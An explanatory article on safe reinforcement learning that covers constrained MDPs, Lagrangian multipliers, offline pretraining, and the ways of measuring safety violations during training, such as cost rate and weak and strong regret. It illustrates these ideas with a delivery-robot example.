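# Reducing safety violations during early online reinforcement learning with offline pretraining

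## Reinforcement learning with safety constraints, online and from logged data

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. An agent that does not yet know what is dangerous will sometimes do dangerous things. This harms nobody in a simulator, where most training has taken place so far. But in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected that some agents would have to train in the real world, because interactions between people and machines are hard to simulate well. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to keep such agents within stated limits. One of its methods is offline pretraining, in which the agent learns from records of past behaviour before it starts to act, in the hope that it will make fewer dangerous mistakes early on.

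Take a delivery robot that carries parcels through an office building and must not hit people or walls.

### States, actions, rewards and costs

At each time step, the robot is in a state s, which covers its position and speed, the people and walls its sensors detect, and the address on the parcel. It takes an action a, such as turning or speeding up, then enters the next state s′ and receives a reward r, a number that might be small for each metre of progress and large for a delivery. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and the robot learns by changing its policy. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a round of 1,000 steps. This setup is a Markov decision process if the next state depends only on the current state and action, and possibly on chance, such as whether a person steps left or right.

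Rewards often arrive late, so most algorithms also learn a value function, a prediction of the total reward still to come. The version that matters most here is Q(s, a), the expected total after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. As Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the prediction obeys a recursion known as the Bellman equation:

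Q(s, a) = r + γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

E is the expected value, a′ is the policy's action in the next state, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes distant rewards count for less. The value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state the robot reaches next. A critic is a neural network trained to satisfy this equation.

Constrained reinforcement learning represents safety with a cost c, separate from the reward. In the benchmark of Ray and colleagues, the default cost is 1 for a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 for any other step. Ray and colleagues give two reasons not to subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision instead. First, nobody can compute in advance which penalty produces the desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small teaches unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may teach the robot to do nothing. Second, a fixed penalty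 doesn't account for the need to be safe during training, even if it eventually yields a safe policy.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two numbers apart. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of an episode under policy π, and C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then:

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ b

People choose the cost limit b. Ray and colleagues set it to 25 for a benchmark with episodes of 1,000 steps, which permits unsafe contact in 2.5% of steps on average. The operator of a delivery robot would want a limit close to zero for contact with people but could tolerate more contact with walls. A CMDP can include several costs, each with its own limit. Some authors add up the cost over an episode without discounting, as here, while others discount future cost as they discount future reward.

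The CMDP limits only a policy's expected total cost, so it allows unsafe steps and even episodes whose total cost exceeds b. For example, a policy that causes no unsafe steps in half its episodes and 50 in the other half has an expected cost of 25, which exactly meets a limit of 25. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares this constraint with stricter ones, including limits that must hold in every episode or at every step. The expected-total form is popular largely because it is convenient. Cost has the same structure as reward, so it has its own value function, Qc(s, a), which obeys the same recursion with c in place of r. The network that learns this function is called the cost critic.

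### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

Standard algorithms maximise one quantity and have no place for a constraint. The usual way round this is an old device from optimisation theory, the Lagrangian, which folds the constraint into the objective:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − b)

Training looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible and for the λ, at or above zero, that makes it as small as possible. Hold λ still for a moment. The term λ × b is then a constant, and what remains is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward minus λ times cost. The Lagrange multiplier λ is therefore a price: at λ = 2, an unsafe step cancels two units of reward. What distinguishes it from the fixed penalty is that the price moves. After each round of training the algorithm measures the cost of the current policy and applies the update

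λ(t+1) = max(0, λ(t) + step size × (measured cost − b))

Suppose λ starts at 1, the step size is 0.035 and the cost limit is 25. If the robot's average cost per episode is 65, λ rises by 0.035 × 40 = 1.4, to 2.4. If the next policy's average cost is 15, λ falls by 0.35, to 2.05. Six more measurements of 15 would bring λ to zero. The maximum in the formula keeps it from going lower, since a negative λ would reward the robot for collisions.

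In deep reinforcement learning, the two critics estimate Q(s, a) and Qc(s, a). The algorithm alternates between adjusting the policy to lower −Q(s, a) + λ × Qc(s, a), averaged over states from its stored experience, and adjusting λ. *SGPC* (2026) still describes this as a typical approach, and it can be added to most standard algorithms.

In theory, for the right λ, solving the penalized problem also solves the constrained one, but that λ is hard to find. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on eight simulated tasks with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, and found that the best value depended heavily on the task and on the limit. They then compared a well-chosen fixed λ with the update above (the example uses their starting value and step size) and with a more elaborate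 update rule. No method was best in every case. On a task similar to the delivery robot's, in which a small robot drives to a series of goals past hazardous areas, the standard update earned an average return of 6.6 under a cost limit of 10 and 22.8 under a limit of 25. At the looser limit, all three methods finished with average costs above 25, though two exceeded it only slightly.

Lagrangian training therefore pushes a policy towards the cost limit but does not guarantee that it stays below. The multiplier also reacts only to costs the robot has already incurred. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) linked this delay to overshoot and to violations during training. Still, when Ray and colleagues ran PPO, a standard algorithm, with and without a multiplier in 18 environments, the constrained version's excess over the cost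 limit at the end of training was less than 3% of the unconstrained version's. Its return was only 24% of the unconstrained version's.

### Who acts in the world, and when harm can occur

The discussion so far has assumed that the robot can measure the cost of its current policy, which it can only do by driving. In online learning, the agent gathers its own experience, usually with the latest policy, and uses it to improve the policy. Many online algorithms also reuse old experience, but each new policy still adds fresh data. Harm can occur throughout training, starting with the first episode, when the policy may be no better than random.

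In offline learning, the algorithm trains only on a fixed record of states, actions, rewards and costs, without acting in the environment. The behaviour policy is whatever produced that record, such as human drivers with remote controls, an older navigation program, or a mixture of policies whose details nobody kept. Levine and colleagues stress that the data never change during training and that the policy acts only once training is complete. Bad learning therefore cannot hurt anyone during training, but harm may have occurred earlier, while the behaviour policy was collecting the data, and it can occur later, when the finished policy controls the robot.

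Offline-to-online reinforcement learning uses offline data for pretraining and online interaction for fine-tuning (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025, *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*). The robot arrives in the corridor with a policy, and often with critics and the old data as well, and continues learning there. For the constrained case, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, describe the aim as a safe warm start followed by a limited amount of online fine-tuning under the constraint. Harm is still possible from the first online episode, as in purely online learning, but the robot should have learned more by then. How much more depends on what an algorithm can learn from a fixed dataset.

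### Distribution shift and the unreliable critic

Suppose the log comes from cautious human drivers. It contains thousands of cases where the robot slowed down behind a person, and none where it sped through the gap between a person and a wall. Speeding through the gap is therefore an out-of-distribution action for that state. A neural network will still output a number for it, but that number depends on whatever the network happened to learn from other situations.

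The Bellman equation used in training needs the value of a′, the action that the current policy would take in the next state, which may differ from the action the human driver took. Once the learned policy departs from the behaviour policy, the critic has to estimate values for actions and states that the log does not cover. This mismatch is called distribution shift, and *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error. The error spreads because the wrong value for a′ becomes part of the training target for the previous action, and then for the action before that.

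The errors don't cancel out, because the algorithm searches for actions with high predicted value and so tends to settle on those the critic overrates. With a cost critic, it tends to settle on actions whose cost the critic underrates. Shooting the gap may look both fast and harmless, and then a higher λ gives no protection, because it multiplies a predicted cost of nearly zero. Logged data make this worse in one respect, because, as Chen and colleagues note, most of the recorded state-action pairs in safe reinforcement learning carry no cost, so the cost critic has few examples of danger to generalise from.

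Fujimoto and colleagues measured how bad this problem gets on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. In their most telling experiment, two agents ran the same algorithm on the same data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. When they trained an agent on a million steps from an expert, it soon chose actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn the task. These experiments involved only reward, but a cost critic learns by the same recursion, and there is no reason to expect it to avoid the problem.

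An agent learning online tends to correct the same error, because it tries the action it overrates, sees the result and revises its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this a useful form of exploration. For the delivery robot, however, the result that corrects the estimate may be a collision. An agent learning offline cannot try the action, so it never corrects the error.

Offline algorithms therefore limit how far the policy can depart from the logged data. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a second network to propose only actions that resemble the logged ones, and let the critic choose among those. Other methods make the critic pessimistic by lowering the predicted reward, or raising the predicted cost, of actions outside the data. The most restrictive approach is to imitate the log outright. This largely prevents distribution shift, but *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*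 (2026) points out that it often leaves the agent no better than the behaviour policy. How far to let a policy stray from its data is a constant trade-off in offline learning, and the case for staying close is stronger than usual when the policy controls a robot that must not hit people.

### The test beds

Nearly all experiments on these questions use a few shared suites of simulated tasks. The best known began as OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), in which a robot moves to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. The robot is either a point that can turn and move, a car with two driven wheels and a free-rolling third, or a four-legged walker. It has to avoid hazardous areas, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins, in a layout that changes randomly with each episode. In the delivery robot example, the pillars would correspond to walls and the gremlins to people.

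Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym as *Safety-Gymnasium* because the software linking the original to its physics simulator had been unsupported since 2021. They also added robots, multi-agent tasks, camera-based tasks, and locomotion tasks with a speed limit. Bullet-Safety-Gym is a similar suite with a different physics simulator and shorter episodes. Its agents (a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant") move along a track or circle within bounds.

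Offline learning needs logs as well as environments. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual source, DSRL, which holds more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. To cover a wide range of rewards and costs, Liu and colleagues trained agents with safe reinforcement learning under many different cost limits, pooled their trajectories and thinned out near-duplicates. A company's log of its delivery robots would probably be much narrower, with many uneventful trips and very few accidents.

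All of these are simple simulations. Ray and colleagues describe their environments as inspired by safety problems in robotics "though not exact simulations of" them. In Safety Gym, for example, a hazardous area is a circle on the floor that the robot can drive through while a counter goes up. Such suites let researchers compare algorithms on equal terms and count thousands of violations without hurting anyone. A low count is evidence about the algorithm, but only weak evidence about how often a real robot would hit someone.

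## What it means to be safe over a whole learning lifetime, and how it is measured

A delivery robot that learns in a building full of people needs to be safe during training as well as afterward, because the policies it tries along the way also affect them. Researchers often call an agent safe if its final policy meets the cost limit, but this definition doesn't cover the earlier policies. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) describe a guarantee that covers the entire process, from learning to operation, as a longstanding goal of the field.

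### Lifetime safety

Let π₁ be the policy that the robot runs in its first online episode, π₂ the policy it runs in the second, and so on. C(πₖ) is the expected total cost of an episode under policy πₖ, and b is the cost limit. The robot has lifetime safety if:

Pr( C(πₖ) ≤ b for every k = 1, 2, 3, … ) ≥ 1 − Δ

In words, with probability at least 1 − Δ, every policy the robot runs from its first online episode onward has an expected cost of at most b. This limit still applies after learning stops, so if the robot keeps its last policy for ten years of deliveries, that policy has to meet it too.

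Chance enters this definition in two places. The expected cost C(πₖ) averages over what can happen in an episode, such as how many people are in the corridor. The outer probability covers the learning process, because the logged data and the robot's own experience determine which policies it runs. If Δ were 0.05 and a company could repeat the whole process many times, with fresh data each time, at least 95% of the repetitions would contain no policy over the limit. The definition does not restrict how far policies in the other 5% may exceed the limit.

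A guarantee that every policy in a learning lifetime will be safe, with 95% probability for the whole lifetime, is much stronger than a guarantee that each policy, taken separately, is safe with 95% probability. Under the weaker guarantee, small risks accumulate over many episodes, so most lifetimes could include an unsafe policy. Wachi and colleagues prove the stronger kind of guarantee for a method that learns its policy offline and adjusts only two numbers online.

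Lifetime safety is hard to check by experiment. An agent that changes its policy after every episode provides only one sample of each policy's cost, and one episode with a cost of 40 does not show that the policy's expected cost is above a limit of 25. In a simulator, researchers can pause training and test a policy over many episodes that are excluded from the lifetime total, but in a real building any violations during those tests count toward it.

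### Final policies, single episodes and single steps

Other safety requirements differ from this one in which policies they cover and in how strictly they treat each policy.

The narrowest safety guarantee covers only the final policy. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, argue for guarantees about that policy because people deploy a single policy and need it to meet the constraints directly. Many earlier proofs don't establish even this. Lagrangian training tends to oscillate, so a proof may cover only the average of all the policies tried, and the last one can still exceed the limit. Their argument fits a robot that finishes training in a simulator before it is deployed, but a robot that learns on the job deploys every policy it tries. If its expected cost is 300 per episode in the first month and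 10 afterwards, it passes the test for the final policy but fails the test for lifetime safety.

As for strictness, the 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues sets out seven common ways to write a safety constraint. One of them requires the total cost to stay within the limit in every episode:

Pr( total cost of the episode ≤ b ) = 1

The earlier policy, with a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half, fails this test under a limit of 25, but a robot that always runs it still has lifetime safety.

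Another constraint in the survey applies to each step, with a limit ξ on the cost of a single step:

Pr( cost of the step ≤ ξ ) = 1, for every step

If an unsafe step has a cost of 1 and ξ is 0, the step limit forbids all unsafe steps. A robot that brushes against a wall for 20 steps in each episode then stays within a total limit of 25 per episode but breaks the step limit every time. When costs come in degrees, a robot can instead stay within the step limit and exceed the total limit. Suppose the cost of a step rises from 0 to 1 as the robot gets closer to a person, and ξ is 0.1. A robot with a cost of 0.05 at each of 1,000 steps never breaks the step limit, but its total cost of 50 exceeds the limit of 25. The survey also describes a step limit that varies over time, which suits a vehicle on a road where the speed limit changes.

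When b and ξ are both zero, these differences in strictness disappear. Costs are never negative, so an expected total cost of zero means that unsafe steps have probability zero. The differences matter because people usually set the limit above zero.

Another type of constraint limits the chance that anything unsafe happens during an episode. Wachi and colleagues report that this constraint is hard to solve directly, and that some researchers instead use the fact that the chance of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. If a robot's expected number of contacts with people is 0.01, the chance of any contact is at most 1%. However, a low chance of an unsafe step does not guarantee a low expected number. A robot with a 1% chance of scraping along a wall for 300 steps has an expected count of 3.

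### Measuring violations over a training run

Researchers usually record what the agent did and compute summary statistics from it. Let Cₖ be the observed cost of training episode k, K the number of episodes and T the total number of steps.

The final cost is the average cost of the last policy over a set of test episodes. It estimates how dangerous the agent will be from now on and leaves out everything that happened on the way. The cost rate, which Ray and colleagues proposed in 2019, covers all of training:

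cost rate = (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_K) / T

Ray and colleagues call this choice "potentially controversial" but defend it. A lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe things happened per step, and the rate can be compared between runs of different lengths. It also counts costs below the limit, which they think is right because equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk. Finally, multiplying the cost rate by the average episode length gives the average cost per episode, which can be compared directly with b. They concede that widely varying costs can produce the same rate as steady ones, and that a long run can average out a bad start. For example, a robot that takes 10,000 unsafe steps in its first 100,000 and none afterwards has a cost rate of 0.1 after 100,000 steps but 0.01 after a million, even though the number of unsafe steps is the same.

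Two other measures look only at episodes over the limit:

violating episodes = number of episodes with Cₖ > b

cumulative excess = sum over all episodes of max(0, Cₖ − b)

Counting violating episodes gives a cost of 26 the same weight as a cost of 500, while the cumulative excess also reflects the size of each violation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) separately reports the share of training episodes over the limit and the average excess within those episodes. The product of these two values and K is the cumulative excess.

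For the gravest accidents, the natural measure is the chance of any violation:

Pr( at least one unsafe step in episodes 1 to K )

A single training run shows only whether a safety violation occurred, so researchers have to repeat the whole run many times to estimate the chance of one. If that chance is one in a thousand, a hundred runs will probably contain no violations.

None of these figures takes account of whether the robot delivered any parcels. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, therefore tracked successes and violations together, in tasks where a violation ends the episode:

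ratio = (successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

Thananjeyan and colleagues divide successes by violations, after adding 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero. This ratio summarizes the trade-off between completing tasks and staying safe, but it is easy to misread. An agent with 100 successes and no violations scores 101, and one with 1,000 successes and nine violations scores 100.1. Whether those records are equally good depends on how much harm a violation causes. The added 1 also has a large effect when counts are small. An agent that never moves scores 1, the same as an agent with five successes and five violations. Readers who care about safety need the separate counts, which are in the paper's supplement.

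### Weak and strong regret

Theorists measure the same thing under the name of regret, which in learning theory is the total amount by which an agent falls short of a standard over all its episodes. For constraints the standard is the limit b. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguished two versions, which later work calls weak and strong:

weak regret = sum over all episodes of (C(πₖ) − b)

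strong regret = sum over all episodes of max(0, C(πₖ) − b)

Weak regret counts a policy under the limit as a negative number, which cancels part of an earlier or later violation, while strong regret counts it as zero, so nothing cancels. For example, an agent that alternates between policies with expected costs of 50 and 0 under a limit of 25 has a weak regret of 0 and a strong regret of 12,500 after 1,000 episodes. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that driving overly safely in one episode does not make up for crashing a vehicle into a wall in the previous one. A bound on strong regret also bounds weak regret, as *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (2024) notes, but the reverse does not hold.

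The same cancellation affects reward. A policy that breaks the limit can earn more than the best policy that respects it. Its shortfall in reward is then negative, which offsets the shortfall from other episodes with poor performance when they are added together.

Strong regret is similar to the cumulative excess, but it uses each policy's expected cost instead of its observed cost. Under a limit of 25, a single policy with an episode cost of either 0 or 50, each equally likely, has zero strong regret however long it runs. Its observed excess, however, grows by 25 in about half its episodes. Zero strong regret therefore means that every policy's expected cost was within the limit, though some episodes may have exceeded it.

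This example shows how far the measures can diverge. The cost limit is 25 per episode, and each agent runs for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Agent A incurs a cost of 125 in each of its first 100 episodes and 15 in each of the other 900. Agent B incurs a cost of 26 in every episode. The costs are deterministic, so expected and observed costs are the same.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
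| Average cost per episode | 26 | 26 |
| Cost rate per step | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Signed excess (weak regret) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Positive excess (strong regret) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Violating episodes | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average excess per violating episode | 100 | 1 |
| Final cost | 15 | 26 |

Neither agent has lifetime safety. Both have the same cost rate and weak regret, but A has ten times the strong regret of B, while B has ten times as many violating episodes. Only A ends with a safe policy. If both continue for another 100 episodes, A's weak regret falls to zero despite its early violations, while its strong regret stays at 10,000. B's strong regret keeps growing by 1 per episode and reaches A's only after 10,000 episodes in total.

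Which agent is preferable depends on the harm the unsafe steps cause. If every unsafe step does the same small damage, the two agents have done equal damage so far, and A is the better one to keep. If the building's occupants would tolerate 26 light contacts per round but not 125, A would have been stopped before its 101st episode.

The difference between the two kinds of regret matters in practice for Lagrangian methods. Efroni and colleagues proved bounds on strong regret for algorithms that solve the constrained problem as a linear program, but only on weak regret for Lagrangian algorithms, and left open whether strong regret could be bounded for those too. Müller and colleagues attribute the gap to oscillation in the training method itself. They added terms that damp the oscillation and proved that strong regret then grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation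 per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof covers problems small enough to list every state in a table. In their experiments on simple environments, only the damped method behaved as the theory predicts.

Theory has since moved further towards the strict measure. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) uses a safety margin that shrinks over time to keep the total violation nearly constant as episodes accumulate. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves a bound without cancellation for an agent that repeatedly chooses a controller. The weak measure is still used, however. In its experiments, *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) adds up the signed differences over all rounds of training and replaces a negative total with zero only at the end, so safe rounds can cancel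 unsafe ones.

### Violations in the logged data

The definition of lifetime safety begins with the agent's first online episode, so these measures don't count any unsafe actions that people or programs took while collecting the log. An agent trained offline takes no unsafe actions while it learns, as Wachi and colleagues point out, but collecting the log may have involved some.

People sometimes cause those violations on purpose. Thananjeyan and colleagues' method learns about danger from recorded violations, and they acknowledge that collecting this data means violating constraints in the environment. For their navigation tasks, they started the agent in various places and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. They collected data the same way for an experiment with a real surgical robot arm and 3D-printed obstacles. Their success ratio covers only online training, so it leaves out the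 violations made while collecting this data.

The reason to include these violations in the total is that a collision does the same damage whether it happens before or after training starts. A company that has to crash robots to obtain a log, and then reports only the crashes after pretraining, leaves out part of the harm. Ray and colleagues did not discuss logged data, but they wanted the measure of safety to cover all of the agent's experience, which supports counting these violations. Leaving them out also distorts comparisons. In the experiments of Thananjeyan and colleagues, most of the rival methods used a danger predictor pretrained on the same data, so ignoring the violations in that data was fair among them. Two simpler rivals did not use the predictor, and the pretrained method had a head start over them that the ratio does not reflect.

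One argument against counting violations from data collection is that the log often exists already. A company that has run delivery robots for years has a record of their accidents, and no decision about the next robot can undo them. Many agents can also learn from one log, and counting all its violations against each agent would count the same accidents repeatedly. Violations during data collection may also be milder. A slow bump into a foam block with an engineer at the stop button is less serious than a collision with a visitor, even if both add 1 to the count. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that simple hand-written policies or supervised robots can collect the data, which spares the learning agent many uncontrolled violations.

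Whether to count the violations in the offline log depends on the decision being made. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot would cause 800 collisions while learning online from nothing and 50 after pretraining. If the log already exists, using it prevents 750 collisions. If the company has to cause 500 collisions to create the log, the total is 550, and pretraining prevents only 250. If creating the log causes 900 collisions, the total is 950, which is worse than learning from nothing. But if four robots share that log, each one's share is 225 collisions and its total is 275. Readers can do this calculation for their own case if a paper reports the violations in the log and the violations online separately.

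The standard benchmark datasets also need a figure for the safety violations that occurred during data collection. Liu and colleagues collected their datasets from agents that were learning online, so a real company that collected its log the same way would already have put some earlier robots through the dangerous early period of learning.

### What papers of 2025 and 2026 report

Many recent evaluations measure safety only at the end of training. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of planning and scheduling problems, computes its metrics from average reward and cost in evaluation episodes. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) measures its violation rate on separate test episodes. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots cost during training for four environments, but its main table, which covers 11 environments,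 gives only the results of finished policies. This practice makes sense for an agent that will train in a simulator and be deployed once it is safe, but it provides little evidence about the safety of an agent that has to learn in the real world.

Wachi and colleagues, who study lifetime safety, also report the cost of each method's resulting policy in their main table. An appendix figure shows the cost while their method is still adjusting its settings online. They report that the method stayed safe during this search too, but that a small number of unsafe deployments may occur in practice. *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, one of the two suites they used, can be used to study safety during training, though its documentation places this outside its scope.

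The benchmark in *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) lets us compare the two views on the same runs. The main results give the final policy's cost, averaged over 128 test episodes, and count a policy as safe if this average is below 25. For four of the methods, on the easiest version of each task, an appendix adds a measure of cumulative violation, which is the average excess over the limit during training, divided by the limit. Agent A would score 0.4 on this measure and agent B would score 0.04.

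The two views give considerably different results. P3O, an algorithm that raises its penalty on cost as violations continue, did best in the main results, earning the highest reward among safe methods in 8 of 24 combinations of task and difficulty. But it also had the highest cumulative violation of the four methods on all but one task. On a task where a simulated humanoid must move forward under a speed limit, P3O's average excess was greater than the limit itself. All four methods finished that task with a safe policy, but three had broken the limit during training. The fourth, FOCOPS, stayed within the limit throughout but barely learned the task.

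A few other 2026 papers also measure safety during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports the average cost over all training episodes, along with the share and size of violations. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports the number of violations during training and the point by which 90% of them had occurred, which shows whether they came early or late. *CSPO* measures how long an algorithm takes to return to safety after a violation and how often it exceeds the limit. The second measure excludes the first 30% of training, so Agent A, whose violations all occur in the first 10%, would get a perfect score on it.

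## Why violations cluster in the first phase of online learning

Agent A in the last comparison broke the limit only in its first 100 episodes. Offline pretraining makes most sense if real agents behave like this, because logged data can best replace the experience an agent would otherwise gather at the start. Wachi and colleagues assume, without testing it, that safety is especially hard to ensure early in online learning. There are good reasons to expect violations to cluster early, but the evidence is patchy and some agents do not follow the pattern.

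### What a new agent lacks

An agent that learns from scratch starts with random network weights or, in problems small enough for a table, a policy that gives every action equal probability. The harm this causes depends on the task. A delivery robot that steers at random in a corridor soon hits a wall. In one task from Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark, a spider-like robot incurs a cost whenever a forbidden leg touches the ground, so it will probably violate the constraint until it learns to lift that leg.

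The agent also has to try unsafe actions to learn that they are unsafe. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) concludes that an agent that receives a 1 when it fails and a 0 otherwise must fail a few times if it learns purely online. Müller and colleagues likewise note that in any unknown CMDP, without further assumptions, the agent cannot know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it at least once. If the cost limit is zero, a single trial can exceed it. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes initial violations as unavoidable in a car-racing task with a cost limit of zero, and compares methods by how fast violations add up afterwards.

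Most of these lessons come early because the robot soon meets the common hazards. Suppose it needs one collision to learn to avoid each of 20 hazards. Ten of them each appear in one episode out of ten, and the other ten each appear in one episode out of a thousand. After 50 episodes, the robot will have hit nearly all the common hazards but, on average, only 0.5 of the rare ones. About half of its 20 collisions therefore happen in the first 50 episodes, and the rest are spread over thousands more.

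A cost critic can generalize from one wall to others, but it too is untrained at first. In the method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, the agent screens its actions with a safety critic, which predicts the chance of failure. The agent samples up to 100 candidate actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk, even if none meets the safety threshold. While the critic's weights are still random, this choice is effectively arbitrary.

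Exploration makes matters worse, because an agent in search of better behaviour has to try things it has little experience of. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that a coherent exploration strategy could do even more harm than random moves, since it can pursue a bad plan for a long time. In the theory of reinforcement learning, the preference for the unknown is an explicit part of the algorithm. The agents of Efroni and colleagues estimate the cost of an action as:

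estimated cost = average observed cost − margin

The margin shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. Suppose a shortcut past a busy doorway has a cost of 0.5 each time and the margin is 0.8/√n. After one trial, the estimated cost is −0.3, so the shortcut looks safer than an action with no cost. After 16 trials, the margin is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.3. Efroni and colleagues subtract the margin so that the agent never rules out the best safe policy because of too little data, but this makes the agent underestimate danger most where it has the least experience. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) uses the same kind of estimate and notes that it tends to make states look safe at the beginning of learning.

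### The multiplier starts low and lags

Under Lagrangian training, even an agent with accurate critics can exceed the cost limit for a while, because the multiplier λ, which weights cost against reward, starts too low. Efroni and colleagues start λ at zero, as do Stooke and colleagues, so the agent initially pursues reward alone. Chen and colleagues note that reward still dominates the policy updates while λ is small.

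A simple case shows how long this can last. Take a cost limit of 20 and three episodes per update, as in one of Chen and colleagues' experiments. Suppose the initial policy has a cost of 100 per episode, the step size is 0.01, and the policy stays as it is until λ reaches 8, when it becomes safe. Each update then adds

0.01 × (100 − 20) = 0.8

to the multiplier, which needs 10 updates to get from 0 to 8. In that time the agent runs 30 episodes, each 80 over the limit, for a total excess cost of 2,400.

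Surprisingly, a less dangerous initial policy would not reduce this total. With a cost of 60 per episode, λ rises by only 0.4 per update and takes 20 updates to reach 8, and 60 episodes at 40 over the limit again make 2,400. The reason is that λ is simply the accumulated excess multiplied by the step size. As long as λ never hits its floor of zero,

total excess = episodes per update × (needed λ − starting λ) / step size

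The agent has to accumulate this much excess before the multiplier reaches the needed value. Starting the multiplier at 5 would cut the total to about 900, but nobody knows the needed value in advance, and it changes as the policy learns. Pretraining the policy does not solve this by itself, because offline training does not supply a multiplier that matches the policy.

A step size of 0.1 would cut the total to 240. Stooke and colleagues tried a wide range of step sizes on a simulated four-legged robot and found that larger ones reduced and eventually removed the swings in cost. But the robot also earned less reward, because the multiplier jumped between extremes. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) attributes unstable training in a vehicle-control task to a multiplier that grew too fast after violations, causing very large policy updates.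 That experiment used a single random seed, so it is weak evidence.

Stooke and colleagues looked for a better rule in control engineering. The standard update corresponds to integral control, which responds only to accumulated error. They added a term for the current error and another for its trend:

λ = K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost

With K_I = 0.01, K_P = 0.05 and no derivative term, the multiplier λ in the example jumps to 4.8 at the first update and reaches 8 at the fifth. But the proportional term vanishes once the cost is back at the limit, and the accumulated excess in the integral term must then hold λ at 8 alone. In this simple model, the total excess is therefore the same as without the proportional term, but the cost falls sooner and swings less afterwards. The derivative term can raise λ while the cost is still below the limit, and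 it prevented overshoot in the paper's experiments.

Later work has refined such controllers but has not solved the problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still aims to correct delayed multiplier responses, and argues that oscillation gets worse when a neural network supplies a separate multiplier for each state.

### Bounds on violation during learning

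Ignorance of danger, the margin in the cost estimate and the shortfall in the multiplier should all shrink with experience, so cumulative violation should rise steeply at first and then flatten. Theorists have proved limits on how large it can get. For agents that plan each episode with a linear program, Efroni and colleagues showed that, with high probability:

strong regret after K episodes ≤ about √(S × N × H⁴ × K)

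S is the number of states, H the number of steps in an episode, and N the largest number of next states that can follow one action. "About" means that the formula omits constants, logarithms and a term that does not grow with K. With a hundred times as many episodes, the bound allows ten times as much total violation, so the average allowed per episode falls to a tenth. The bounds for Lagrangian agents also grow as √K but cover only weak regret, in which safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones.

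The bound on strong regret for the damped Lagrangian method of Müller and colleagues grows as K^0.93, almost as fast as K. Between a thousand and a million episodes, the average violation it allows per episode falls by 38%, compared with 97% under a √K bound. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) closed this gap with a method whose strong regret grows as √K. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) gives a √K bound without cancellation for problems described by linear functions of a set of features, which can be too large for a table. Its algorithm counts only estimated violations when updating the multiplier, so safe episodes do not offset them.

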